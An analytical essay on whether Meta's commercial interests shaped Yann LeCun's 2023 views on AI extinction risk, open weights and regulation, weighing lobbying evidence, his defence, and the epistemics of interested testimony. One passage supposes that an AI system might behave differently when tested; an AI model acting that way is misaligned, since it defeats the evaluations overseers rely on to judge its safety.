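# Did Meta's commercial interests bias Yann LeCun's views on AI risk?

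## What LeCun and his critics said in 2023

Yann LeCun is a French-American computer scientist who helped to develop deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's most prestigious prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and journalists often call the three the "godfathers of AI". In a post hosted on Hugging Face, LeCun recalled that he and Mark Zuckerberg announced a new AI research laboratory at Facebook, now Meta, in December 2013. LeCun (2023), in *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, introduced himself to the US Senate's intelligence committee as both a Meta employee and a professor at New York University. Olson (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather*, reported that LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after twelve years.

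While he was Meta's chief AI scientist, LeCun became the best-known scientific opponent of the view that AI threatens human survival, and some of his critics suspected that his employer influenced his position. A conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest, such as an employer's profit, could unduly influence a person's judgement, even if it does not. LeCun's job gave him a conflict of interest, but whether it influenced him is disputed. If it did, he might have said things he did not believe, or he might have engaged in motivated reasoning, which is sincere reasoning that a person steers, often without noticing, towards a conclusion he has reason to want.

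Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained to predict text, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Meta's Llama. Llama is an open-weight model, meaning anyone may download and run its trained parameters. LeCun and most of the press loosely call such models "open source". LeCun's most persistent opponent was Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI.

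### LeCun's three claims

In 2023, LeCun defended three claims that his readers often took as a single position: that the risk of extinction is negligible, that open weights are safer, and that governments should regulate products but not research.

He put the claim about extinction most bluntly in June, in the week that Meta held an event in Paris for reporters. Kahn (2023), in *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*, reported the word he became known for, and Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, quoted the longer "preposterously ridiculous". LeCun expected superhuman AI, but thought it would stay under human control. One of his reasons was that intelligence does not bring a wish to rule. Tangermann, in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*, quoted his remark to the *Financial Times* that if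 it did, Einstein would have been rich and powerful. Another was that current LLMs plan and reason badly, so human-level AI needs scientific advances that nobody has yet made. He gave no probability in these statements, so "negligible" is a summary of what he said rather than his own estimate.

LeCun argued not only that the benefits of open weights outweigh the dangers, but that open platforms "*increase* safety and security", as he wrote in another post in the Hugging Face collection. He thought this was as true of AI as of operating systems and the software that runs the internet, and he argued that if AI helps attackers, it helps defenders too. He also favored open systems for a political reason. He expected AI assistants to come to hold most of human knowledge and culture, and he thought only open systems, to which everyone could contribute, would represent all of it.

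LeCun opposed regulation less broadly than his opponents sometimes suggested. "I am not anti-regulation", he wrote, and he accepted rules for products that use AI, such as driving assistance. He objected to rules on research and development, especially limits on how much computation a developer may use, and to any rule that would make open models illegal or difficult to release. TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one* reports that he told *WIRED* the same thing.

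Meta's interests bear more directly on some of these claims than on others. Meta was giving Llama away, so the claim about open weights was a defence of its product strategy, and the claim about regulation concerned costs that Meta would have to bear. The claim about extinction is a forecast about a technology. It could benefit Meta less directly, by giving people who accept it less reason to restrict what the company does. People can also hold one of these claims without the others. Musk has warned of extinction and attacked closed AI companies in the same years. By LeCun's account, Tegmark told him that existential risk and open source were separate questions.

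### From the pause letter to the Munk Debate

Two public appeals set off the year's argument, and later reports sometimes confused them. In March, Bengio, Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed an open letter that called for a six-month pause in AI development. In May, Bengio joined Hinton and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in signing a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from A.I. should be a global priority". Fortune (2023) distinguished between the two, but the news site DailyAI wrongly listed Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as supporters of the March letter. The error matters because LeCun later accused both executives of self-interest, and it implies that they had asked for a pause in their own work.

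LeCun opposed the pause at once, in a recorded conversation with Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain. Ng introduced him as Meta's chief AI scientist in the opening lines of *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. LeCun's employer was also clear to his audience in the Senate.

On 2 April he blamed the alarm on what he called the myth of the "hard take-off", the idea that humanity is doomed the minute someone switches on a superintelligent system. Later that month he told Tegmark that worrying now about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend, was like worrying about turbojet safety in 1920, before anyone had built a turbojet. Until somebody had a credible design for human-level AI, he said, "we are discussing the sex of angels". The worst outcome he allowed for was that people would fail to make such systems safe and would therefore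 not deploy them. He returned to aviation in TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, saying that nobody would have built the first transatlantic jet, skipped the tests and put a thousand passengers in it, and that airliners became safe through decades of careful adjustment.

The comparison works well against the idea that an untested machine will take over on its first day, but less well against the fear that companies in a race will release a system whose faults their tests have missed. It relies on developers seeing the danger in time and holding back. LeCun stated this assumption in June, when he told the BBC, as TechSpot reported, that "if you realize it's not safe you just don't build it". The assumption is partly a judgement about engineering and partly about how companies such as Meta behave.

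Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who thinks that superhuman systems would probably kill everyone, challenged LeCun on this in April. LeCun had argued that society already uses corporate law to keep superhuman entities, namely corporations, in check. Yudkowsky answered that people don't add up that way, and that all of Meta's employees together might not be more brilliant than the mathematician John von Neumann. LeCun also complained that talk of doom was frightening people, including teenagers. Yudkowsky replied that LeCun was a leading employee of Facebook and had "contributed to a *lot* of cases of teenage depression". He added that LeCun's conduct could not excuse Yudkowsky's own.

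Yudkowsky's retort brought LeCun's employer into the dispute six months before Tegmark's remark about lobbying. Yudkowsky alleged hypocrisy but did not write that Meta's money had shaped LeCun's opinion of AI risk. Some people who discussed the exchange online did make that charge, citing Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to get people to understand something when their salary depends on not understanding it.

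LeCun seems to have underestimated how isolated he was at that point. He told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on Facebook that neither Hinton nor Bengio gave any significant probability to AI killing everyone. Aaronson objected that Hinton had just called it "not inconceivable" and that Bengio had signed the pause letter. By the end of May, both had signed the statement on extinction.

In June LeCun and Tegmark took opposite sides in the Munk Debate, a Canadian public debate, on whether AI poses an existential threat. LeCun later recalled asking Tegmark why he was not worried that some students in his nuclear physics class "could be baby Hitlers". The question is part of his case for openness: universities teach knowledge that a few students could misuse, and no one proposes restricting it.

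### The October exchange about lobbying

The accusations of self-interest peaked in the last days of October, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. On 29 October Tegmark wrote to LeCun on X that he would "love to hear you make arguments rather than acronyms". He thanked Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, for realising that the arguments for existential risk "can't be refuted with snark and corporate lobbying alone". He credited such arguments to people including Hinton and Bengio, but also Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

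Tegmark hinted, but did not write, that LeCun's employer had shaped LeCun's beliefs. He named neither Meta nor any lobbyist, but a reader who knew where LeCun worked could easily make the connection.

LeCun replied the same day and turned the charge around. He wrote that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei "are the ones doing massive corporate lobbying at the moment". He accused them of attempting regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to serve their own interests. (The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* lists Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, instead of Amodei, but LeCun's post names Amodei.) He also said that he had made plenty of arguments.

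LeCun made a different accusation against Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio. He said they were not seeking regulatory capture themselves but were "giving ammunition" to those who were. He addressed the phrase "your fearmongering campaigns" to them, although NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim* leaves the impression that he meant the three executives. He argued that public fear would lead governments to restrict AI research and development, and that open models would be "regulated out of existence". A few companies on the American west coast and in China would then control the systems through which everyone gets information, which would harm democracy and cultural diversity. This argument depends heavily on the claim that regulation would eliminate open models. Rules that apply only above a certain size, or that exempt open models, would not have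 the effect he feared, so his argument is strong only against rules without such limits.

Hassabis replied on Tuesday 31 October. "I pretty much disagree with most of those comments from Yann," he told CNBC, and he denied that DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture. He described three groups of risks: near-term harms such as misinformation and bias, misuse by bad actors, and the longer-term problem of keeping very capable systems under control. He said work on that last problem had to start early, not "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening". His denial proves little, since a company engaged in capture would deny it too, and DeepMind was then closely informing the British government's approach to AI. But LeCun had offered no evidence about Hassabis's motives either, and in another post from around this time he conceded that "Demis, at least, is sincere in his claims".

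Ng, who had taken a similar position to LeCun's, told *The Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open source. Hinton replied that this "conspiracy theory" did not fit the fact that he had left Google so that he "could speak freely about the existential threat". He also mocked the case for open weights, writing, "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer."

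Hinton's departure from Google is good evidence against the idea that the fear of extinction is merely a product of corporate strategy, because he left one of the companies that supposedly profited from it. It does not refute LeCun's claim about him. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) quoted LeCun's reply that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business by banning open research. Hinton could do that even after leaving Google. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, made a related charge when she called the belief in existential risk a "quasi-religious ideology" and said that Big Tech was using it to promote its products.

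LeCun was less careful about motives in another post that day. He wrote, with a smiling emoji, that at least one Big Tech company, plainly Meta, was "open sourcing AI models and not lying about AI existential risk". He was praising his employer during a dispute about employers' interests, and the word "lying" is hard to reconcile with his concession that Hassabis was sincere. On 1 November he restated his view of the law, this time using "we": "What we are opposed to is regulating AI research and development." He did not say whether "we" meant Meta or supporters of open AI in general.

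### The quarrel over the EU AI Act

In November the argument turned to the EU's AI Act, which would bind Meta. The European Parliament wanted the act to cover foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build their applications. Its draft would require developers to document their models, manage the risks and have independent experts test the models before putting them on the market. Germany, France and Italry rejected this and proposed that the developers regulate themselves. The Innovator's *The EU AI Act's Endgame* placed LeCun among the opponents of the Parliament's plan and noted that his "day job" was at one of the few global providers of such models. Hinton and Bengio took the other side, signing letters which argued that only the developers could deal with risks inside the models, and that the rules would affect fewer than twenty companies.

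LeCun's distinction between products and research does not settle this dispute. The Parliament's tests would apply when a company placed a model on the market, which looks like a rule about products. LeCun's side, however, regarded a foundation model as a technology and only the applications built on it as products.

His chief ally was Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022 and now an adviser to Mistral, a French maker of open-weight models that he had co-founded. The two had been on the same side since at least 30 June, when LeCun signed an open letter that O had helped to organise against the Parliament's version, according to Lincoln Daily News. On 26 November O and Tegmark argued on X. Tegmark wrote that "former officeholders should not engage in political activities related to their former portfolio" (Meyer, 2023, *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*).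 This complaint about a conflict of interest was much plainer than the October remark, but Tegmark directed it at O, not at LeCun, who had held no public office.

LeCun defended O and described Tegmark's remarks as "ignominious accusations of corruption". He also called AI doomers the "useful idiots" of the proprietary AI industry, a ruder version of his October charge. When someone blamed "big tech" for a last-second attempt to exempt LLMs from the Act, he answered, in a post in another Hugging Face collection, that the fight was between open and closed AI, not between Big Tech and the people. He listed Meta on the open side, with Mistral, IBM and "the entire startup ecosystem".

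By then both camps were alleging regulatory capture. LeCun accused the closed laboratories of it, while Tegmark warned the press that it threatened the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter. In *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that nearly everything Tegmark had said about regulation that week was true, though he sided with LeCun on whether LLMs understand language.

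Marcus went further in December, after negotiators reached a political agreement on the Act. LeCun had written that the regulation of foundation models was "added late in the text". In *Meta's Chief AI Officer is lying about the EU AI Act*, Marcus called this a flagrant lie and traced the idea to a French government proposal of May 2022. He also placed LeCun among the "big tech executives that would need to deal with it", which comes close to a charge of self-interest. But his case against the statement rests on the date, which anyone can check without knowing who pays LeCun.

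Later still, a writer for the website 80 Level made the charge most plainly. The writer was not much reassured to hear a man with a financial stake in AI's progress say that it is safe, and concluded that "the conflict of interest is just too apparent to ignore". LeCun did have a conflict of interest, which he had never hidden, but the claim that it changed his beliefs needs separate evidence.

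## The case that Meta's interests shaped his views, and his defence

### What Meta gains by giving models away

Meta earns most of its money from advertising, including $41.4 billion in a single quarter, according to Sherwood News' *Meta thinks it could make up to $1.4 trillion from AI*. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, so a good free model takes customers from them while costing Meta few sales. In a July 2024 public letter, "Open Source Is the Path Forward", Zuckerberg wrote that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" the way it would for closed providers. Goldman (2024), in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, read the letter as Zuckerberg stating plainly that Meta was not giving Llama away out of altruism.

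Developers outside Meta find faults in its free model, make it cheaper to run and adapt it to new uses, and Meta can put their improvements into its own products. David Evan Harris, a former manager of responsible AI research at Meta, told Nover, in *Why Meta opened up*, that openness "gets a lot of people to do free labor for Meta". Once the free model is nearly as good as the paid ones, rivals also find it harder to charge for theirs. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, described this to Goldman as "commoditizing the market". When models are cheap, the advantage passes to companies that own something scarcer, such as Meta with its billions of users.

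If enough developers build on Llama, its design also becomes a standard. The Decoder compared this to Android, Google's smartphone operating system, and suggested that Meta could make money from additional services. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* quotes Zuckerberg's claim that Meta had already saved billions by publishing its server and data-centre designs, as suppliers standardised on them. Zuckerberg also had a defensive motive, because Apple and Google control the app stores through which Meta reaches phone users, and he did not want to depend on a competitor again for AI.

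Meta wrote the licence for Llama 2 to protect these gains. Fortune (2023) reported that any company with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for permission to use the model, and that nobody could use it to improve a competing language model. Meta also did not release the training data.

Meta earns some money directly from Llama. The Daily Star's *Meta's Llama AI generates revenue through cloud hosting deals, lawsuit reveals* reported, citing an unredacted court filing, that Meta takes a share of what hosting companies earn from the models. The filing was from *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit that writers brought over the use of their books to train Llama. According to the ruling, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (U.S. District Court, N.D. California, 2025), Meta estimated that its revenue from generative AI would be $2 billion to $3 billion in 2025 and between $460 billion and $1.4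 trillion over ten years. Those figures cover all of Meta's generative AI, including products that would earn money even if Llama were closed, so they are a better measure of Meta's stake in AI rules in general than of its stake in open weights.

According to Goldman, some Meta executives asked how the company could ever charge for a product that customers had got for free, and others worried about its legal position if someone used Llama for hacking. Even in 2024, Abhishek Nagaraj, a professor at Berkeley's business school, found the policy of giving Llama away "hard to justify" on purely economic grounds. So in the summer of 2023, an employee who wanted only to please Meta could have supported or opposed the policy.

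### The rules that would have cost Meta money

Meta's interest in light regulation was less debatable. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* describes a 134-page document that Meta sent to member states during the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. It set the texts of the European Commission, Parliament and Council beside a column headed "Meta's suggestion", which reworded dozens of articles. Meta objected to Parliament's proposals that developers of models like Llama publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on and report environmental costs. The copyright duty could have been expensive, so Meta would have had reason to resist it whatever LeCun thought about extinction. According to the Kadrey ruling, Meta had failed to license the books it wanted and decided in spring 2023, after staff took the matter to Zuckerberg, to train on copies from LibGen, an online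 library that ignores copyright.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, also found that Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, had urged the Commission to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, and that OpenAI had argued likewise. LeCun drew nearly the same distinction, between products and research. The closed companies' lobbying in Brussels therefore fits a shared industry interest in lighter rules better than it fits his claim that closed laboratories were using fear to outlaw open ones.

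SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, threatened open release more directly. State Senator Scott Wiener wanted developers of very large models to test them and give "reasonable assurance" that they would not enable disasters such as mass-casualty weapons. Understanding AI explained that this was especially hard for Meta because the duty extended to derivative models, which other people make by training the original further. Such training easily removes safeguards, and Meta cannot control what others do with downloaded weights, so the only way to comply might have been to keep the weights private.

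By July 2024 the bill applied only to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Fines could reach a tenth of the training cost, or $10 million for a $100 million model. Meta earned that much from advertising in about half an hour, so even with punitive damages, the bill threatened Meta's strategy more than its finances. The largest Llama 3.1 model had taken 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half the threshold, so Meta was defending models it had not yet built.

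Rob Sherman, a Meta vice-president, wrote to Wiener that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Wiener answered that the bill did not ban open-sourcing. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that Google and Microsoft also sent long letters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

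This fight shows how a forecast about extinction can be worth money. One of the bill's sponsors was a group headed by Dan Hendrycks, a computer scientist who estimated an 80 percent chance that powerful AI would pose an existential risk. Understanding AI observed that strict rules make sense if large models are that dangerous but look excessive if they are not. When LeCun, a Turing Award winner, calls the danger preposterous, he therefore weakens the case for laws like this one, whether or not he has Meta in mind.

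### LeCun before the Senate

LeCun himself put part of Meta's case to legislators. His written statement to the Senate intelligence committee, dated 19 September 2023, gives only his Meta title on its cover, although the text puts his New York University (NYU) chair first. He wrote that "at Meta, we believe" it is better to develop AI openly. He set out the company's five principles for responsible AI and praised the voluntary White House commitments it had joined. He also argued that an open model "creates an industry standard", which he presented as a public benefit. Zuckerberg later described this to investors as a goal for Llama.

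LeCun told the senators that his work did not involve "developing products or policies". In the paragraph before, he had listed advising Meta on AI strategy among his duties. Both statements can be true, but a strategic adviser is closer to the business than the quoted words suggest.

LeCun was speaking for Meta on openness and regulation that day, but he did not simply repeat what suited the company. He allowed that not every model can or should be open. He never mentioned extinction, so the claim that had made him notorious that summer was not part of Meta's case.

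### From interest to statement

Critics thought LeCun's views suited Meta too neatly. He advised the company on strategy, and all three of his claims helped it. The journalist Perrigo, in *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist*, said LeCun personified an approach that put unwelcome pressure on rivals' AI businesses. Musk was cruder, accusing LeCun on X in May 2024 of "just following orders" (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

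People discussing LeCun's quarrel with Yudkowsky online in April 2023 made a more careful version of this argument. Several thought his arguments were too poor to be explained by ignorance, and cited Upton Sinclair's remark about how a salary can keep someone from understanding. One pointed out that LeCun had offered corporate law as proof that people can control powerful entities, while working for a company that had faced a lawsuit over alleged complicity in genocide. This is a better argument than simply citing his pay, because it identifies something specific that a Meta employee might prefer not to see. But inferring from LeCun's bad arguments that his salary shaped his views persuades only people who already think the arguments are bad.

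Meta's commercial interests could have influenced LeCun's statements in four ways. The company could have censored him, he could have censored himself to avoid trouble, he could have engaged in motivated reasoning, or Meta could have hired and promoted him because he already thought this way.

Censorship fits the evidence worst. In June 2023, at the time of Meta's press event in Paris, LeCun was predicting that LLMs were a passing fad, as Kahn reported, even though Meta was building them into its products. When he left Meta, he told the *Financial Times* that people there would like him to stop calling LLMs a dead end on the way to superintelligence, but that his "integrity as a scientist" did not allow it (The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). One participant in the online discussion added that someone who had been gagged could say nothing. Meta surely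 did not tell LeCun to spend so much time ridiculing people on X.

However, his frankness about LLMs is weaker evidence than it seems. It may have annoyed Meta's engineers, but it also implied that dangerous AI was a long way off, which suited the company's lobbyists. It also doesn't show whether Meta would have tolerated a chief scientist who called Llama too dangerous to release.

Self-censorship is harder to rule out. Another participant supposed that LeCun wrote partly for someone in Facebook's personnel department, and guessed that fewer than one person in ten would speak freely if it hurt their company. When told that LeCun could have stayed silent, the participant replied that the pressure might come in the middle of an argument. For example, someone tempted to concede a point he can't answer might imagine explaining the concession at work, and accuse his opponent of frightening people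 instead. LeCun did accuse Yudkowsky of frightening people, but nobody has produced evidence that he did it to avoid such a concession.

LeCun had less to fear from his employer than most people do, because he had been a professor at NYU since 2003 and kept the post throughout his time at Meta. The Decoder argued that a researcher of his standing could choose his employer, so his statements should reflect his beliefs rather than corporate strategy. His NYU post and his standing make fear of dismissal an unlikely motive. They are weaker evidence against milder pressures, such as not wanting to embarrass colleagues. Such pressures could have kept him from posting concessions, and readers would have no way to tell.

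LeCun's freedom to leave Meta is hardly a defence against the charge of motivated reasoning, since he could be free to leave and still want the company to be right. He seldom answered the charge of bias directly. He came closest in his exchange with Musk, where he called himself "a scientist, not a business or product person" and cited more than 80 technical papers since January 2022. The papers show that he was a working scientist, but this doesn't quite answer the charge, because scientists also reason towards what they want.

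Goldman's account of the debate over Llama 2 does not fit that self-description well either, because the reasons it gives for open release are business ones. LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's research laboratory FAIR, felt strongly that open release would make the model more powerful, sooner and at lower cost. It could also help Meta catch up with its rivals.

LeCun may also have had motives that had little to do with Meta's profits. In November 2022 FAIR released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific texts, and withdrew it after three days of public anger over its false and offensive output. When asked later why Meta had restricted access to the first Llama, LeCun replied that last time "people threw vitriol at our face". The participant who doubted that he was gagged suspected that he held a personal grudge. If that is right, resentment of his field's critics may have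 biased his judgement more than Meta's revenue did, and he would have felt it wherever he worked.

The most evidence supports selection, meaning that LeCun joined a company that already suited his views. He recalls that his first question when Zuckerberg recruited him in 2013 was whether the lab could share its research and code freely. He argued that no one company has all the good ideas, and Zuckerberg told him not to worry, because Facebook already open-sourced its platform software. If LeCun remembers this correctly, he believed in openness before Meta paid him.

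LeCun's account of his 2013 conversation with Zuckerberg supports his sincerity, but the public could still have heard a slanted sample of expert opinion, even if every expert was honest. Meta made him chief AI scientist in 2018, and the title helped him get a hearing from reporters and senators. A researcher who thought open weights were reckless would probably not have kept that title. The 2013 conversation also concerned research and software in general, which is different from releasing the weights of a capable language model, and nothing in LeCun's account suggests that he and Zuckerberg discussed extinction.

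### Whether LeCun shaped Meta's policy

LeCun's best defence is that his views shaped Meta's strategy, not the reverse. The Decoder suggested in 2023 that he might have started Meta's open strategy himself, and later reporting supports this. According to Nover, LeCun proposed opening the first Llama when Meta felt left behind by ChatGPT, and Zuckerberg agreed despite warnings from the company's lawyers. In Goldman's more detailed account, Meta gave that model only to approved researchers, until somebody leaked it. LeCun told her that requests then came in from people who thought an open Llama could create an entire industry, "like a new internet". He wrote on X at the time that this demand had convinced Meta's leaders that the benefits of opening Llama 2 would far outweigh the risks.

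Meta's leaders argued every week about whether to open source Llama 2. At the VivaTech conference in 2026, LeCun recalled that he and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, had pressed hard for release, until Zuckerberg said, "Yeah, we're going to open source Llama 2. Tell me how." (French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*) Because LeCun had to persuade Meta to support open release, the company's interests cannot easily explain his own support for it.

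Most of this story comes from LeCun, although Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, confirmed that Zuckerberg had consulted people on every side. The story also suggests that LeCun had a different interest, because someone who has argued for a policy wants it to turn out well. He called fears of extinction preposterous in June 2023, a month before Meta released Llama 2 and probably while the weekly debates were still going on. Admitting then that advanced AI might be catastrophic would have helped his opponents inside the company. The more credit he takes for Meta's strategy, the harder it is for him to present himself as a scientist who stood apart from the business.

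In public he relied on his political argument for openness, telling the Lex Fridman Podcast in *Transcript for Yann Lecun* that he considered the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else". Zuckerberg used a similar argument, but so did Lina Khan, then the head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who did not work for Meta. LeCun also kept pressing for open models after Meta's executives had discussed "de-investing" in Llama, as Quartz reported. On open weights, he can point to a belief that he held before he joined Meta and argued for inside the company. He has no comparable defence of his view on extinction risk, because nobody has described him having to persuade Meta that the risk was negligible.

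## When a speaker's interests are a fair reason for doubt

A circumstantial ad hominem argument attacks a claim by pointing to the speaker's circumstances or interests instead of the claim's merits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* lists it among the standard fallacies and gives the example of industrialists whose studies show that their factories pollute within legal limits. People may reject the studies as self-serving, but the studies could still be sound. Similarly, even if Meta profits when people believe that AI will not kill them, that belief could still be true.

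Textbooks usually say that such attacks have no bearing on the merits of what the speaker said. The philosopher David Hitchcock argues in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* that they are not a distinct fallacy. Douglas Walton, who wrote several books on personal attack in argument, treated the circumstantial version in *Formalization of the Ad Hominem Argumentation Scheme* as a defeasible argument, meaning one that gives its conclusion some support until somebody answers it well. He attached critical questions to each such argument. For a charge of bias, he would ask what evidence there is of the bias and whether the speaker ought to be impartial in that kind of conversation. Senators who consult a scientist, for example, hope for an impartiality that nobody expects from a salesman discussing his product.

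### Argument and testimony

LeCun's employer matters more when he gives testimony, which he asks listeners to believe on his word, than when he makes an argument, which they can check for themselves. His comparison of AI safety work in 2023 with work on turbojet safety in 1920 is an argument. Listeners can judge whether the two cases are alike in the respects that matter without considering who pays him. A critic might object, for example, that an AI system might behave differently when it is being tested, whereas a jet engine does not.

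In his October 2023 exchange with Tegmark, LeCun wrote that very few of their academic colleagues believed in the doomsday scenarios. He cited no survey, so readers had to take his word for it. In deciding whether to believe him, they could fairly consider that he worked for Meta and that he had misjudged Hinton's and Bengio's opinions that spring.

Most expert arguments rely partly on testimony. LeCun's turbojet comparison depends on the premise that nobody in 2023 had a credible design for human-level AI, and few listeners could judge that. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls such statements esoteric because people outside the field cannot tell whether they are true. Listeners can therefore assess the form of LeCun's analogy without knowing who employs him, but they have to trust him or someone else on the state of the technology.

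Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson should choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, the experts' interests and biases, and their past success. He included interests partly because they are often easy to discover, and he noted that they can distort even sincere opinions. He concluded that a layperson should favour the unbiased expert if there is excellent evidence of bias in one, no evidence of bias in the other, and no other reason to prefer either.

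The dispute over extinction does not meet those conditions, because the heads of rival laboratories also have interests. Credentials do not help much either, because LeCun shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. Alvin Goldman thought an expert's past success might be the best evidence of reliability, but no one can build a record of correct forecasts about human extinction.

Counting how many experts hold a view can overstate the evidence for it. Alvin Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even a thousand followers would add no evidence, because they would agree with him whether he was right or wrong. A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when he is wrong. This applies both to LeCun's appeal to his colleagues and to the long lists of signatures on the other side.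 Experts who share an employer or a source of funding may also share a bias, and if they do, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent experts.

### How much to discount an interested expert

Probability can be used to calculate how a speaker's interest affects the weight of their testimony. Suppose a listener starts with a belief of 0.5 that the risk of extinction is negligible. A neutral expert would call the risk negligible with probability 0.8 if it is and 0.2 if it is not. For an expert with an interest in calling it negligible, those probabilities are 0.95 and 0.6. Because the listener started at 0.5, their new belief after hearing an expert call the risk negligible is the first probability divided by the sum of the two, which is 0.8 for the neutral expert and about 0.61 for the interested one.

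| Speaker and statement | Probability if the risk is negligible | Probability if it is not | Listener's new belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral expert says "negligible" | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 that it is negligible |
| Interested expert says "negligible" | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.61 that it is negligible |
| Interested expert says "dangerous" | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.89 that it is dangerous |

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely an expert is to make a claim if it is true than if it is false. It is 4 for the neutral expert and about 1.6 for the interested one, so the interested expert's reassurance is weak evidence, but still evidence, that the risk is negligible. If he would say the same thing whatever the truth, the ratio would be 1 and the listener should keep their probability at 0.5. His reassurance would be evidence of danger only if he were more likely to give it when the danger was real,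 and a financial interest alone gives no reason to expect that.

A statement against the speaker's interest is stronger evidence than the same statement from a neutral speaker. Hearing "dangerous" from a neutral expert would raise the listener's belief in danger to 0.80, but hearing it from the interested expert raises it to 0.89, because he would hardly ever say so if the risk were negligible.

The discount matters most when experts disagree. If two neutral experts contradict each other, the listener's belief in danger stays at 0.5. If the interested expert says "negligible" and a neutral one, who reached his view independently, says "dangerous", that belief rises to about 0.72. A listener who treats LeCun as interested and Hinton as neutral will therefore side with Hinton before hearing any arguments.

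These numbers are invented. The important one is 0.6, the probability that someone in LeCun's position would call the risk negligible even if the evidence pointed to danger. His critics would put it near 0.95, which would make his opinion almost useless as evidence. His defenders, who point to his professorship and his public criticism of LLMs, would put it closer to the neutral expert's 0.2.

### What studies of sponsorship have measured

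Medicine has the best measurements of how much financial interests change researchers' conclusions. Alvin Goldman cited a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs. In that study, 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by non-profits had unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies.

Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers in Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) and found a smaller effect. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first figure and low for the second. The sponsored studies did not have worse methods by the usual checks, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which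 treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often, which suggests that some of the bias arises when researchers interpret them.

A bias of this size would matter for LeCun's testimony. Suppose an interest turns a third of the neutral expert's "dangerous" verdicts into "negligible" ones. The expert then says "negligible" about 1.33 times as often, which is close to Cochrane's figure for conclusions. Hearing that verdict now raises the listener's belief that the risk is negligible to 0.65 instead of 0.80.

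The comparison with medicine is loose, however. Trial data limit what researchers can plausibly conclude, but a forecast about extinction has no such data behind it, so a commercial interest could influence it more easily. Cochrane had only four papers on whether sponsorship affects findings about harm, which is closer to LeCun's subject, and could not tell. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reported that findings favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials with only industry funding and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. This could be partly because companies sponsor the trials they expect to succeed. Similarly, Meta may have chosen LeCun because he already held views that suited it.

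In computing, researchers have mostly counted financial ties without measuring their effects. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared large technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. They examined computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Among those whose funding they could trace, 52 per cent had received money directly from a large technology company, and 84 per cent had some financial tie, such as a past job or a student fellowship. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics, 32 had a tie.

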